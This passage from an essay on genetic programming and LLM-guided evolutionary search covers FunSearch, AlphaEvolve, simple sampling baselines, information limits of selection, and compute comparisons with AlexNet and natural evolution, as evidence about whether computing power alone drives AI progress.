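For n = 8, FunSearch found a set of 512 lists, while the best previously known had 496. For n from 3 to 7, it matched the best known sizes. Only four of 140 runs reached 512, but the result is easy to check. For any two lists, exactly one third list would complete a forbidden trio, so a computer needs only to go through the 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that the third list is not in it.

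FunSearch also helped to improve a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with n, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This is still far from the best known upper bound, about 2.756. FunSearch's first improvement reached 2.2184. The researchers then read the evolved program, noticed that it treated certain groups of positions symmetrically, and restricted the search to symmetric solutions. About four fifths of the total improvement came after this change.

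### What happened without each part

The FunSearch group tested its components on one step of the work on that bound, finding a symmetric "admissible set", a collection of lists that shows how to combine small cap sets into large ones. A full-sized set has 3,003 lists. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the results of five runs of each version:

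| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete system, with the language model Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| A single island | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution (the same starting prompt every time) | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder, an open model, instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random mutation instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

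Five runs are too few to distinguish two successes from one or none. The average size of the sets is more informative, and it fell most when the group removed evolution or the skeleton. StarCoder never found the full set, but it found one large enough to improve on the earlier bound.

The random version is the most relevant to GP. The group wrote a mutation procedure that inserted, deleted and altered operations, and tuned it so that it could in principle reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs. Even with those programs as a guide, they kept finding operations they had left out. They let this version generate more than 50 million programs, compared with about two million for a successful run with Codey. The runs reached a plateau, and their best sets were at least 240 lists short of 3,003. Still, random mutation did better than the group had expected, and they took this as a sign of how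 much the skeleton and the evolutionary procedure contributed.

An experiment with two million programs would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers. The group estimated that it would cost $800 to $1,400 and use about 0.5% of the energy used to train StarCoder.

### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. The user supplies a complete starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores.

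In each cycle, the computer draws a parent program from the database, along with other programs as inspiration. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, instructions and any background the user provided, such as equations or research papers. One of two language models then proposes an edit, as a list of passages to find and their replacements. Gemini 2.0 Flash supplied many proposals quickly, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro supplied occasional better ones. The computer applies the edit and scores the new program, usually on easy tests first, so that it does not waste time running poor programs on harder ones. The database combines islands with a version of MAP-Elites to preserve different kinds of good programs.

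| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that can change | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs sampled from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors in parallel |
| Effect of a stronger language model | No benefit | Better results |

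AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which include the ordinary ones. The method taught in schools takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49.

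The record applies only to methods that can be used repeatedly on the blocks of larger matrices, as Strassen's can. Novikov and colleagues point out that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but that those methods could not be used this way. Among methods that can be, 49 had been the lowest count for 56 years, except in arithmetic with only two numbers.

AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for methods like the 48-step one by following gradients, rather than evolving the method itself. The researchers supplied a standard version of the program, and AlphaEvolve improved it through a series of 15 edits. Some edits added random noise to help the search explore, and others added penalties that pushed the values toward whole or half numbers so that the final answer would be exact. The improved program then found the 48-step method by gradient descent, the technique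 used to train neural networks, with settings and penalties that evolution had improved.

The group also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and improved it on about 20%, sometimes only in the sixth decimal place. External mathematicians suggested most of the problems that led to discoveries and advised on how to state them.

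AlphaEvolve's ablations covered matrix multiplication and the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. On both tasks, results got worse when the group removed the background information or gave the model the same starting program every time. Matrix multiplication results also got worse when the group used only a small language model, let only one function evolve, or stopped the prompt's instructions from evolving. Each plotted curve averaged three runs per target.

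### Twenty dollars per problem

Other developers soon wrote open-source systems with the same basic design, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. With equal budgets, it also beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems. In 2026 engineers were adapting AlphaEvolve to specialized software, including programs that calculate on encrypted data (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026).

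Comparing evolutionary systems with each other does not show whether a simpler search would do as well. The same question arose about GP in 1995, with hill climbing as the simpler search. Gideoni, Risi and Gal tested this with two baselines in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026). In random sampling, the language model answers the same prompt many times and the computer keeps the best program. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then writes another after seeing a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors. Both methods select by score only at the end.

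They compared the baselines with ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same prompts with little expert advice, and $20 per problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems and sequential sampling did so on six. Five of the nine show the range of results, with higher numbers better in each:

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve, as published |
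|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

The AlphaEvolve column is only for reference, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and its prompts contained more expert knowledge. Even so, sequential sampling equaled or exceeded AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems. For $20, a much simpler method could match some of the records that AlphaEvolve set in 2025.

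The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem because of the cost, so luck could explain some of the results. But the pattern held elsewhere. On ten difficult optimization tasks, with 50 programs each, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such contests, in six. Random sampling beat AIDE in only two, so letting the model see earlier attempts helped there.

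These findings conflict with the ablations in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, where removing evolution made results worse. Differences between the experiments could explain this. FunSearch used a much weaker model and generated millions of programs, which gave selection more opportunity to improve the results. AlphaEvolve's test without evolution resembled random sampling, but it did not test anything like sequential sampling. The kissing number problem gives the strongest reason to try a longer evolutionary search, because all three methods stopped far below 593 on a $20 budget and AlphaEvolve's ablation showed that evolution helped on that problem.

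Gideoni and colleagues expect their result to hold for larger budgets too. They cite a 2026 paper by George Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple pipeline competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems. This is useful support because several members of that group had worked on AlphaEvolve and had little reason to underrate it, although the finding concerns a different type of task.

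Reformulating the problem helped more than changing the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods in the $20 test reached the same value. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a larger class of functions and make the optimization easier. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement nearly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

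Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing suggests where to place large and small circles and which optimization software to use. The system reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. If one system in a comparison gets better hints, its search method can therefore look more efficient than it is. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), in which Bogdan Georgiev, Terence Tao and two colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems, also reports that a good formulation or the mention of a relevant theorem could determine whether a search succeeded.

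### Learned knowledge and the computing behind it

FunSearch's random-mutation test is the best evidence that blind variation may have held GP back and that learned knowledge was what it lacked. The test kept the same skeleton and scoring but replaced the language model with a hand-written mutation procedure. Generating 25 times as many programs did not make up for the lack of a language model. One such procedure does not represent all of GP, but the test used a real research problem, and the researchers had tried to make the procedure work.

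With a language model proposing the changes, people also no longer have to anticipate every useful building block before the search begins. Koza had to choose a small set of functions for each problem, while a language model can write ordinary Python and add a loop, a library or a known algorithm where one would help.

The $20 tests suggest, however, that with a strong model, breeding from the best programs often adds little. Most of the improvement in those tests came from the model and the evaluator. If GP had lacked only variation, the rest of it should have become valuable once a model supplied that variation. The language model may instead have replaced much of GP as well as supplying what it lacked.

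On the other reading, computing power deserves the credit, because training a language model takes an enormous amount of it. At one floating-point operation per cycle, Koza's thousand-processor cluster would have needed about 28,000 years to perform the roughly 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP that went into training GPT-3, a model from 2020. Nobody in 2000 could have built such a model, even with a full description of how to do it. Searches that use these models take much less energy than training does, since training StarCoder used about as much energy as 200 FunSearch experiments. The same training also serves every later use of the model.

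Both readings can be right, because computing power produced the knowledge. But it could do so only with backpropagation, a suitable network design and a huge collection of human-written code, none of which was part of Koza's method. Using the same power to try more random programs would probably have achieved much less, because FunSearch's random runs plateaued. The amount of power needed also depends on the task. Lehman and colleagues' diff model was tiny by later standards, yet it made coordinated repairs that random mutation could not.

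### The need for an automatic score

A language model can propose a change to almost any program, but the search still needs an automatic way to distinguish good changes from bad ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that FunSearch works best when scoring is efficient, the score shows degrees of improvement, and people can isolate the part of the program that should evolve. In 2023 they gave theorem proving as an example of a task outside its range, because they saw no way to give an unfinished proof an informative score. Later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues shows that this limit can change.

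Other limits are harder to remove. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require manual experiments. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but its main results depend on scores from running code. According to Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, a discovery in mathematics or theoretical computer science needs either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert who certifies it.

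An automatic score can also mislead. Gideoni and colleagues tested searches for "scaffolds", programs that call a language model several times to answer a competition math question. The searches judged each scaffold on about 100 answers, so luck had a large effect on which ones were chosen. On a new set of questions, the chosen scaffolds' accuracy fell by more than 10%, and they did worse than a hand-written scaffold that asked the model several times and took the most common answer. When the most promising candidates were tested again with more repetitions, random sampling found a scaffold about as good as taking the most common of ten answers.

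AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The evaluator, a simulator based on records of past workloads, was more reliable here. Novikov and colleagues tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across the company. The rule recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have sat idle. As with NASA's antenna, the measurements agreed with the simulation, so people could trust the search.

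Building a good evaluator can take longer than running the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often recognized a missing requirement only after seeing early results. Similarly, McConaghy and Gielen had to add a rule whenever an evolved circuit exploited a gap in the existing ones.

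## Why the gains stayed narrow

Evolutionary search produced useful circuits, antennas, formulas, network weights and mathematical constructions, but success in one area seldom made another easier. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | What people supplied | What the search supplied | How computing grew | What carried over to the next problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koza's circuits | Component types, building instructions, simulator, target response | Layout and component sizes | 13,900-fold over five machines | Instructions and software, but no evolved circuits |
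| NASA's antenna | Number of arms, simulator, weighted requirements | Shape of one arm | Little needed; at most 5,000 designs in a run without branches | Software and simulator; people replaced the representation |
| MOJITO's trusted circuit blocks | Library of blocks, rules for combining them, simulator | Choice and sizing of blocks | Reuse cut the need by orders of magnitude | The library |
| General programs | Instruction set, examples of correct output | Short programs | Up to 1.2 million programs per PushGP run | Language and settings, but no evolved code |
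| Simulated creatures | Types of joint, physics, a score such as speed | Bodies and controllers | One PC could repeat the 1994 supercomputer runs by 1999 | The way of describing bodies |
| Avida | Self-copying ancestor, rewards for nine functions | Programs that perform the functions | 12 to 22 million programs per population | Code for simpler functions, within one run |
| Evolution strategies | Network design, task score, often pretrained weights | Changes to the weights | 1,440 processor cores in 2017; a million copies of a network in 2025 | The trained weights |
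| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | Starting program, evaluator, language model | New versions of the code | Thousands to millions of programs, plus the model's training | The language model, and any results that people put into a new prompt |

In most rows, the last column lists what people made rather than what the search found. Five explanations could account for this, and each fits only some of the cases.

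### How much information a score carries

A test that identifies only the best of N programs has N possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 programs and 31 for the 2.15 billion in Galop's population. The larger population takes two million times as many evaluations to yield three times as much information.

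GP normally keeps many parents, and choosing many provides far more information than choosing one. There are about 10²⁹⁹ ways to pick 500 programs out of 1,000, so identifying the better half can provide up to 995 bits of information. But these bits describe the population as a whole. If every new program has only one parent, the eventual winner descends from a single program in each generation and inherits nothing from the other good ones. Crossover can combine material from several lines in one program.

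Researchers disagree about how much information recombination adds per generation. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit on natural evolution that he first published in 1995. He argues that if each pair of parents has N offspring, the useful design information expressed in a species' bodies and behavior cannot grow by more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sexual reproduction. Sixteen offspring per pair would allow three bits. Worden was answering the physicist David MacKay, who calculated in 1999 that mutation alone adds about one bit per generation, while recombination can add on the order of √G bits to a genome of G bits.

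In MacKay's model, each bit of the genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. A random population with 10,000-bit genomes averages 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation, a measure of the spread, of 50. If only the fitter half breeds, the parents average about 5,040. Their children mix bits from two parents, which restores most of the spread, so selection can raise the average by a similar amount in the next generation.

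In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins asks how much information selection can maintain in one individual despite mutation. He imagines a prisoner who can send messages only by selectively breeding fruit flies. A friend outside catches one of the released flies and reads its genome. If the friend caught many flies, the prisoner could send a message through the whole population in a single generation, but each fly would carry only a tiny part of it.

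For a mutation rate of u per position and a population of N, Watkins finds that the limit is on the order of (log N) ÷ u without recombination and 1 ÷ u² with it. At one mutation per 1,000 positions, his formula puts the limit with recombination at about 115,000 bits, if the genome is much longer than 40,000 positions. A population without recombination would have to grow exponentially with 1 ÷ u to reach the same limit.

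Other work also casts doubt on Worden's limit as a general law. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), an older result that equates the cost of selection with the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination. The essay *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* argued for a similar limit, but an addendum reports that a simulation with sexual reproduction did not match it. In a second simulation, by Wei Dai, the amount of information selection could support rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate, as in Watkins's formula.

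Worden mainly objects to MacKay's assumption, shared by Watkins's model, that good bits add up. In an eye or a brain, many details have to fit together, so Worden compares fitness to a product, in which one zero term makes the whole result zero. Whichever is right for living things, a product describes a loop in a computer program better than MacKay's sum does. A neural network's weights are closer to MacKay's assumption, because small changes in many of them can each help a little.

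A score carries little information, which matters when evolution strategies train networks. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies of the model at each step, and even a complete ranking of them carries at most 108 bits, a tiny amount compared with billions of weights. The method could work because the pretrained model already contained most of what it needed.

Language models also make up for how little information selection provides. When programs are sampled from a model and selected only once, at the end, choosing the best of 1,000 adds at most 10 bits, about as much information as one and a half characters of random text. Nearly everything else in the program comes from the model.

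But a shortage of information does not explain every case. In Koza's filter run, selecting the best of 640,000 circuits in each of 32 generations could have supplied about 620 bits. Describing the 14 main components of a seven-rung ladder takes only 210 bits, even allowing 15 bits for the type, position and size of each. In Avida, the population size and number of generations were the same whether or not simpler functions earned rewards, yet EQU evolved only when some of them did. Those rewards made more of the possible information useful, because a score for EQU alone gives no guidance until some program performs EQU.

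### Changes that have to match

Random variation rarely makes several matching changes at once, and a search cannot keep the separate pieces if none of them helps alone. Worden gives the example of a new organ, such as one that detects electric fields, that needs 40 bits of design information before it improves a fish's fitness. If no partial version helped, random guessing would get all 40 bits right about once in 1.1 trillion tries. Galop's longest runs evaluated about a fifth as many programs.

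This explanation fits the slow evolution of sorting programs, the failure of EQU to evolve without intermediate rewards, and the creatures whose bodies could not improve without new controllers. It also fits the plateau that FunSearch reached with random mutation.

Koza's designs largely avoided the problem because one part was often useful by itself. When his group evolved a lens system to match a 1940 patent, the best random design was a single lens of flint glass. It roughly focused light rays along the axis and met none of the other requirements, but this was enough to give selection what Koza calls a "toehold". The run ended with four lenses. In another run, the best random controller only multiplied the difference between a delayed target signal and the output of the system it was controlling. It fell far short of the requirements, but measuring that difference is the basis of feedback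 control.

Antennas, formulas and network weights could also improve in small steps. The difficulty of making coordinated changes therefore explains why GP did poorly at general programming, but not why its engineering successes did not spread further. Language models can write coordinated changes, and they greatly widened the range of programs that evolutionary search could improve.

### The search improves only what the evaluator measures

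Koza says evolved designs differ from patented ones because a fitness measure generally leaves out some of what an inventor considered, consciously or unconsciously. The same omission can make a design useless, as when an evolved circuit exploits an error in the circuit simulator SPICE.

Becker and Gottschlich had similar trouble with software. Early in their runs, programs often went into endless loops because the search raised the score at the expense of running time. They limited how many instructions each program could execute and allowed for a penalty for exceeding the limit. They also ran every candidate in an isolated interpreter, because a random program with access to the disk or the internet could overwrite critical system files or flood a network, and a score based on correct output would not penalize the damage.

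Each of these safeguards makes explicit a requirement that a human programmer would take for granted. Becker and Gottschlich compare a fitness test to a set of unit tests, the small checks programmers run on parts of their software. Such tests can cover nearly everything that matters in a short formula, but writing enough of them to exclude every unwanted behavior in an operating system would be an enormous job in itself.

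The quality of the evaluator explains much about the chip designers' caution, the creatures that scored well by unfolding, and the scaffolds that did worse on new questions. It also explains the success of NASA's antennas, because their simulator agreed well with measurements. But it does not explain why evolved programs stayed short. A computer can check a sorting program exactly and with little computation, yet Stimpson's searches were slow to find even a short one. Tierra's programs did not keep growing more complex either, although Tierra has no explicit score to exploit.

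### Each run starts over

Koza's lowpass and highpass filters have nearly the same ladder structure, yet the computer evolved each from a new population of random circuits. Only the researchers and their software retained anything learned from the first problem. In Turing's terms, ordinary GP performs an evolutionary search but not a cultural one. A programmer can write a sorting routine once and reuse it in every later program, while GP has to evolve the routine again unless someone adds it to the building blocks.

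Reusing code could greatly reduce the computing needed. At the rate in Stimpson's illustration, replacing 12 statements with one call to a stored routine would shorten the search more than 500-fold. The reduction would be somewhat smaller in practice, because each routine in a library adds another option at every position in the program. A large library of rarely useful routines could slow the search down.

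Koza's group found two partial remedies. Its evolved subroutines let a program use the same piece several times, but in the usual procedure they were lost with the rest of the population when the run ended. The group's last machine also produced what Koza calls "parameterized topologies", designs whose component values are formulas instead of fixed numbers. One design can then cover a range of cutoff frequencies, for example. A single run can solve a family of related problems this way, but its result still does not help the computer evolve a different kind of circuit.

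MOJITO's library did carry over between problems, though experts had written it. Lehman and colleagues' work on walking robots is the clearest case of a search building on its own discoveries, because the evolved programs became training data for a second model. Trained network weights also carry over, but Abdi and colleagues observed that training on a new task can erode an old skill.

Koza's successes remained separate partly because each run started from scratch. Digital organisms build on earlier generations throughout a run, but Avida's eventually run out of rewarded functions to evolve, and complexity in Geb rose only logarithmically with scale. Gains therefore keep accumulating only if earlier solutions are retained and there are new problems they help to solve.

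### A small field with poor test problems

GP might also have stayed narrow because too few people worked on it, with too little money and on the wrong problems. In *Open issues in genetic programming*, GP researchers O'Neill, Vanneschi and colleagues (2010) reviewed the field about twenty years after Koza named and popularized the method. They found that GP was being used more, but that researchers had to resolve significant open issues before it could become a "trusted mainstream member of the computational problem solving toolkit". The issues they discuss include how to choose a representation, what makes a problem hard for GP, and how to reuse parts of programs.

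Benchmarks were another concern. *Genetic programming needs better benchmarks* (McDermott, White and colleagues, 2012) argued that some popular test problems were still used mainly out of habit, even though they could be criticized as too easy or as a misleading guide to real-world performance. A follow-up survey, *Better GP benchmarks* (McDermott, Castelli and colleagues), found broad agreement among genetic programming researchers that they needed to choose better problems and run more rigorous experiments. It also found support for a blacklist of common problems that researchers should stop using.

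These criticisms are convincing. Simpler searches beat or nearly matched GP on the 11-multiplexer and the artificial ant, and finding small formulas such as x⁴ + x³ + x² + x now takes very little computing time. A method that improves results on these formulas may not help with a program of a hundred statements, and researchers could work on small problems for years without learning whether it does.

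The PSB1 and PSB2 benchmarks gave researchers harder and more realistic programming tasks from 2015 onward. GP improved on these tasks, but PushGP still solved few of the PSB2 tasks reliably.

The evidence on whether limited resources kept the gains narrow is mixed. The field had produced more than 5,200 articles by 2010, according to a bibliography maintained by Langdon, Steven Gustafson and Koza. Koza had a thousand processors, and in the Parsytec years his group solved nearly every circuit problem it set up. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind developed with far greater resources, still depends on an automatic score.

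The history of evolution strategies is the best evidence that neglect mattered. The method was about fifty years old when Salimans and colleagues made it competitive by using many processors and a technique that made networks respond better to small changes. A larger GP field might have found an equivalent technique for programs, but it is unknown whether one existed that did not depend on a model trained on human code.

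### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes explain the limits of general search methods with a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two search methods that never test the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

An example with three candidates illustrates the reason. If each candidate can score 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments of scores. Whichever candidate a method tests first scores 1 in four of the eight. Whatever the result, each of the other two candidates scores 1 in two of the four remaining assignments. The first score therefore does not help the method choose the next candidate, and the same holds for sets of any size.

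The no-free-lunch theorem does not by itself explain why genetic programming's gains stayed narrow. It averages over all possible ways of assigning scores to candidate solutions, and almost all of these have no pattern. Real problems usually do, as when a small change to a capacitor slightly changes a filter's output. The theorem also applies equally to hill climbing and other search methods, so it cannot explain why one method did better than another on real problems.

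GP does not fully meet the theorem's conditions either. The theorem requires every rearrangement of the scores among the candidates to be equally likely. But the programs x + 1 and 1 + x always give the same output, so if scores depend only on output, rearrangements that give these programs different scores cannot occur.

The theorem does imply that a search method can outperform others only if how it chooses candidates suits the problem's patterns. For Koza's circuits, people supplied much of that fit by choosing components and steps for building them into circuits, both suited to circuit design. For FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, much of it came from what a language model had learned from human code.

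## Whether the record counts against the compute thesis

The history of genetic programming (GP) suggests a short argument against the compute thesis:

1. GP was a general method.
2. Its computing grew about 130,000-fold between 1987 and 2002.
3. Its gains stayed narrow.
4. So AI lacked something besides computing power.

The listed premises are roughly true, but the conclusion also depends on two doubtful assumptions. The first is that the extra computing was enough to show that a sound general method works. The second is that other methods of the time were likely to perform as GP did.

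### A general procedure with specialized parts

Koza's group used the same cycle of selection and crossover for protein sequences, filters and controllers, but people chose the building blocks and the score separately for each field. A critic could say that Koza had a series of specialized methods with a common core.

Sutton counts the 1997 defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by IBM's Deep Blue as a victory for massive, deep search. Deep Blue scored positions with a function that people had written with help from chess masters, and it ran on chips made for chess. If it is an example of a general method, so is GP. Deep Blue could only play chess, so a narrow result does not by itself contradict Sutton's lesson. GP's record is a better test because people tried the same procedure on many problems.

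More basic building blocks would have made GP more general, but they also made evolution far slower in Stimpson's sorting tests.

### How much computing GP received

The 130,000-fold figure combines a 13,900-fold gain in hardware with one unusually long run. Koza's first computer also completed only about 25 million cycles a second, so even a large increase from there may be too little.

The figure also leaves out everything after 2002. In 1999 Bennett and colleagues described a ten-processor machine that cost $18,134 and matched the floating-point speed of the 64-processor Parsytec. They expected computers performing 10¹⁵ operations a second to be in general commercial use between 2007 and 2010. At one operation per cycle, such a computer could repeat Koza's longest run in about 14 minutes.

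Bennett and colleagues also observed that more than a dozen human-competitive results had each taken about 10¹⁴ operations, and they thought it reasonable to expect more such results at that level of computing. Many laboratories could soon run that many operations. Yet the number of entries in the Humies, the annual competition for such results, showed no upward trend from 2013 to 2026. A shortage of computing power is a poor explanation for that, at least for results of the kind Koza had already obtained.

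### AlexNet on a similar budget

Koza's longest run, in 2002, took about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ cycles. Ten years later, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and its win led many researchers to take up deep learning. Training AlexNet took about half as many arithmetic operations as Koza's run took cycles.

A rough calculation gives the figure. AlexNet performs about 1.4 billion operations to process one image, and training costs about three times as much as running because of the backward pass. Its developers went through 1.2 million images about 90 times:

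1.4 × 10⁹ × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

*Training cluster size*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI systems, gives estimates for several others. The table adds them to the figures for Koza's run, AlexNet and GPT-3.

| System | Year | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Koza's run for new controllers | 2002 | 8.6 × 10¹⁷ cycles |
| KN-LM, a language model | 2007 | 7.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
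| SB-LM, a language model | 2007 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Image-recognition network (NORB) | 2011 | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| DistBelief language model | 2013 | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

The two language models of 2007 predicted words from counts of short word sequences. They used more computing than AlexNet but had far less influence on later work. Computing on AlexNet's scale therefore existed years before AlexNet, and several groups used it for other methods.

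The comparison with Koza is only suggestive, because a processor cycle is not the same as a floating-point operation. If his processors averaged one such operation every ten cycles, the run performed about 8.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, a fifth of AlexNet's total. Lists of training compute have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Estimation* says that the institute counts integer operations for some older models, when those were the relevant kind.

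Koza's project used most of its operations on simulations that produced one score per candidate, whereas AlexNet's backward pass produced a derivative for each of its 60 million weights. This difference makes the two amounts of computation harder to compare, but it is also a disadvantage of GP.

Koza's cluster also could not simply have trained AlexNet instead. At one operation per cycle, the computation would have taken about 15 days, but AlexNet's weights fill about 240 megabytes, and each processor had only 64 megabytes of memory. The network connecting the processors was also slow. At the 100 megabits per second reported by Genetic Programming Inc., sending 240 megabytes takes 19 seconds. AlexNet's training involved roughly 840,000 updates to the weights, so sending a full set of changes for each would have taken about six months. Fewer, larger updates would have helped, but GP needed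 far less communication. Each processor sent its neighbors about 2.4 megabytes of programs per generation, which typically lasted 15 minutes. The collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs used to train AlexNet also did not exist in 2002.

AlexNet was itself narrow, since it only sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. It mattered because of what happened when researchers scaled up the same approach. Human Progress' *Training Computation of Notable AI Has Doubled Every Six Months* reports that the computing used to train notable systems had doubled about every 21 months before deep learning took off around 2010. Google's 2023 model Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 million times as much computing to train as AlexNet.

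A defender of GP can object that it never received a comparable increase in computing power. GPT-3's training took about 365,000 times as many operations as Koza's longest run took cycles. But in Stimpson's illustration, where every four extra statements multiply the search by ten, an increase of that size would lengthen the programs GP could find by only about 22 statements, though the exact number depends on constants he invented. Still, anyone deciding how to use a large amount of computing power had better reasons to choose neural networks, whose results kept improving.

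### Natural evolution's computing

The best reply in defense of GP is that even Koza's largest searches were tiny compared with the evolutionary search that produced human intelligence. The 23 runs that Bennett and colleagues tabulated tested about 33 million candidates each. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth.

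They also estimate what it would take to repeat the part of evolution that matters for intelligence. They count neurons instead of organisms, because an engineer evolving intelligence would have to simulate how each candidate's brain develops and learns.

1. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, makes 10²⁴.
2. Other animals bring the total to about 10²⁵.
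3. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, so a billion years is a generous allowance.
4. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP for each second of simulated time. A realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. Models that treat groups of neurons together might need 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one.

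They conclude that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second to fit the billion years into one year of computing. (Their inputs give about 10³⁴ at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer of the day ran at 10¹⁶. They estimate that ordinary computers had been getting ten times faster every 6.7 years, which would add only 15 orders of magnitude in a century.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons has a lower figure. She took the typical ancestor to be a creature like a nematode, a tiny worm with few neurons, and assumed that 10²¹ of them were alive at a time:

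10²¹ creatures × 10⁴ FLOP per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom's simple neuron model implies about 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP over the whole period, 3,000 times the other estimate. Koza's longest run falls short of both estimates by at least 23 orders of magnitude, so its failure to produce general intelligence is unsurprising. This undermines the assumption that GP had enough computing power for a fair test.

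Even if genetic programming would have worked with as much computation as natural evolution used, that wouldn't support the claim that AI's existing methods needed only faster machines. 10⁴¹ FLOP is far more than anyone has since had or could reasonably have expected, so a method that needed it was, for practical purposes, the wrong one.

Engineers might need much less computation than nature did. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells, and that much of natural selection goes toward traits such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, with a series of gradually harder tests. But Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating the reduction, which for all they knew might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's estimate is 23 orders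 of magnitude larger than Koza's longest run, so evolving intelligence in a run of that size could be anything from hopeless to feasible.

The amount of computing may also matter less than what each increase in it achieves. If the computing needed for evolution's search had grown as it does in Stimpson's illustration, 10²³ times as much computing would have let it find programs only about 92 statements longer. Brains did evolve, so either small changes to nervous systems were often useful by themselves or the evolution of brains took extraordinary luck.

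### Whether evolution's success was typical

Shulman and Bostrom point out that a selection effect weakens the common inference from human evolution that a blind search can find intelligence without much luck. Only planets where evolution produced intelligent life have anyone to ask how it arose. Even if that happened on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on most such planets.

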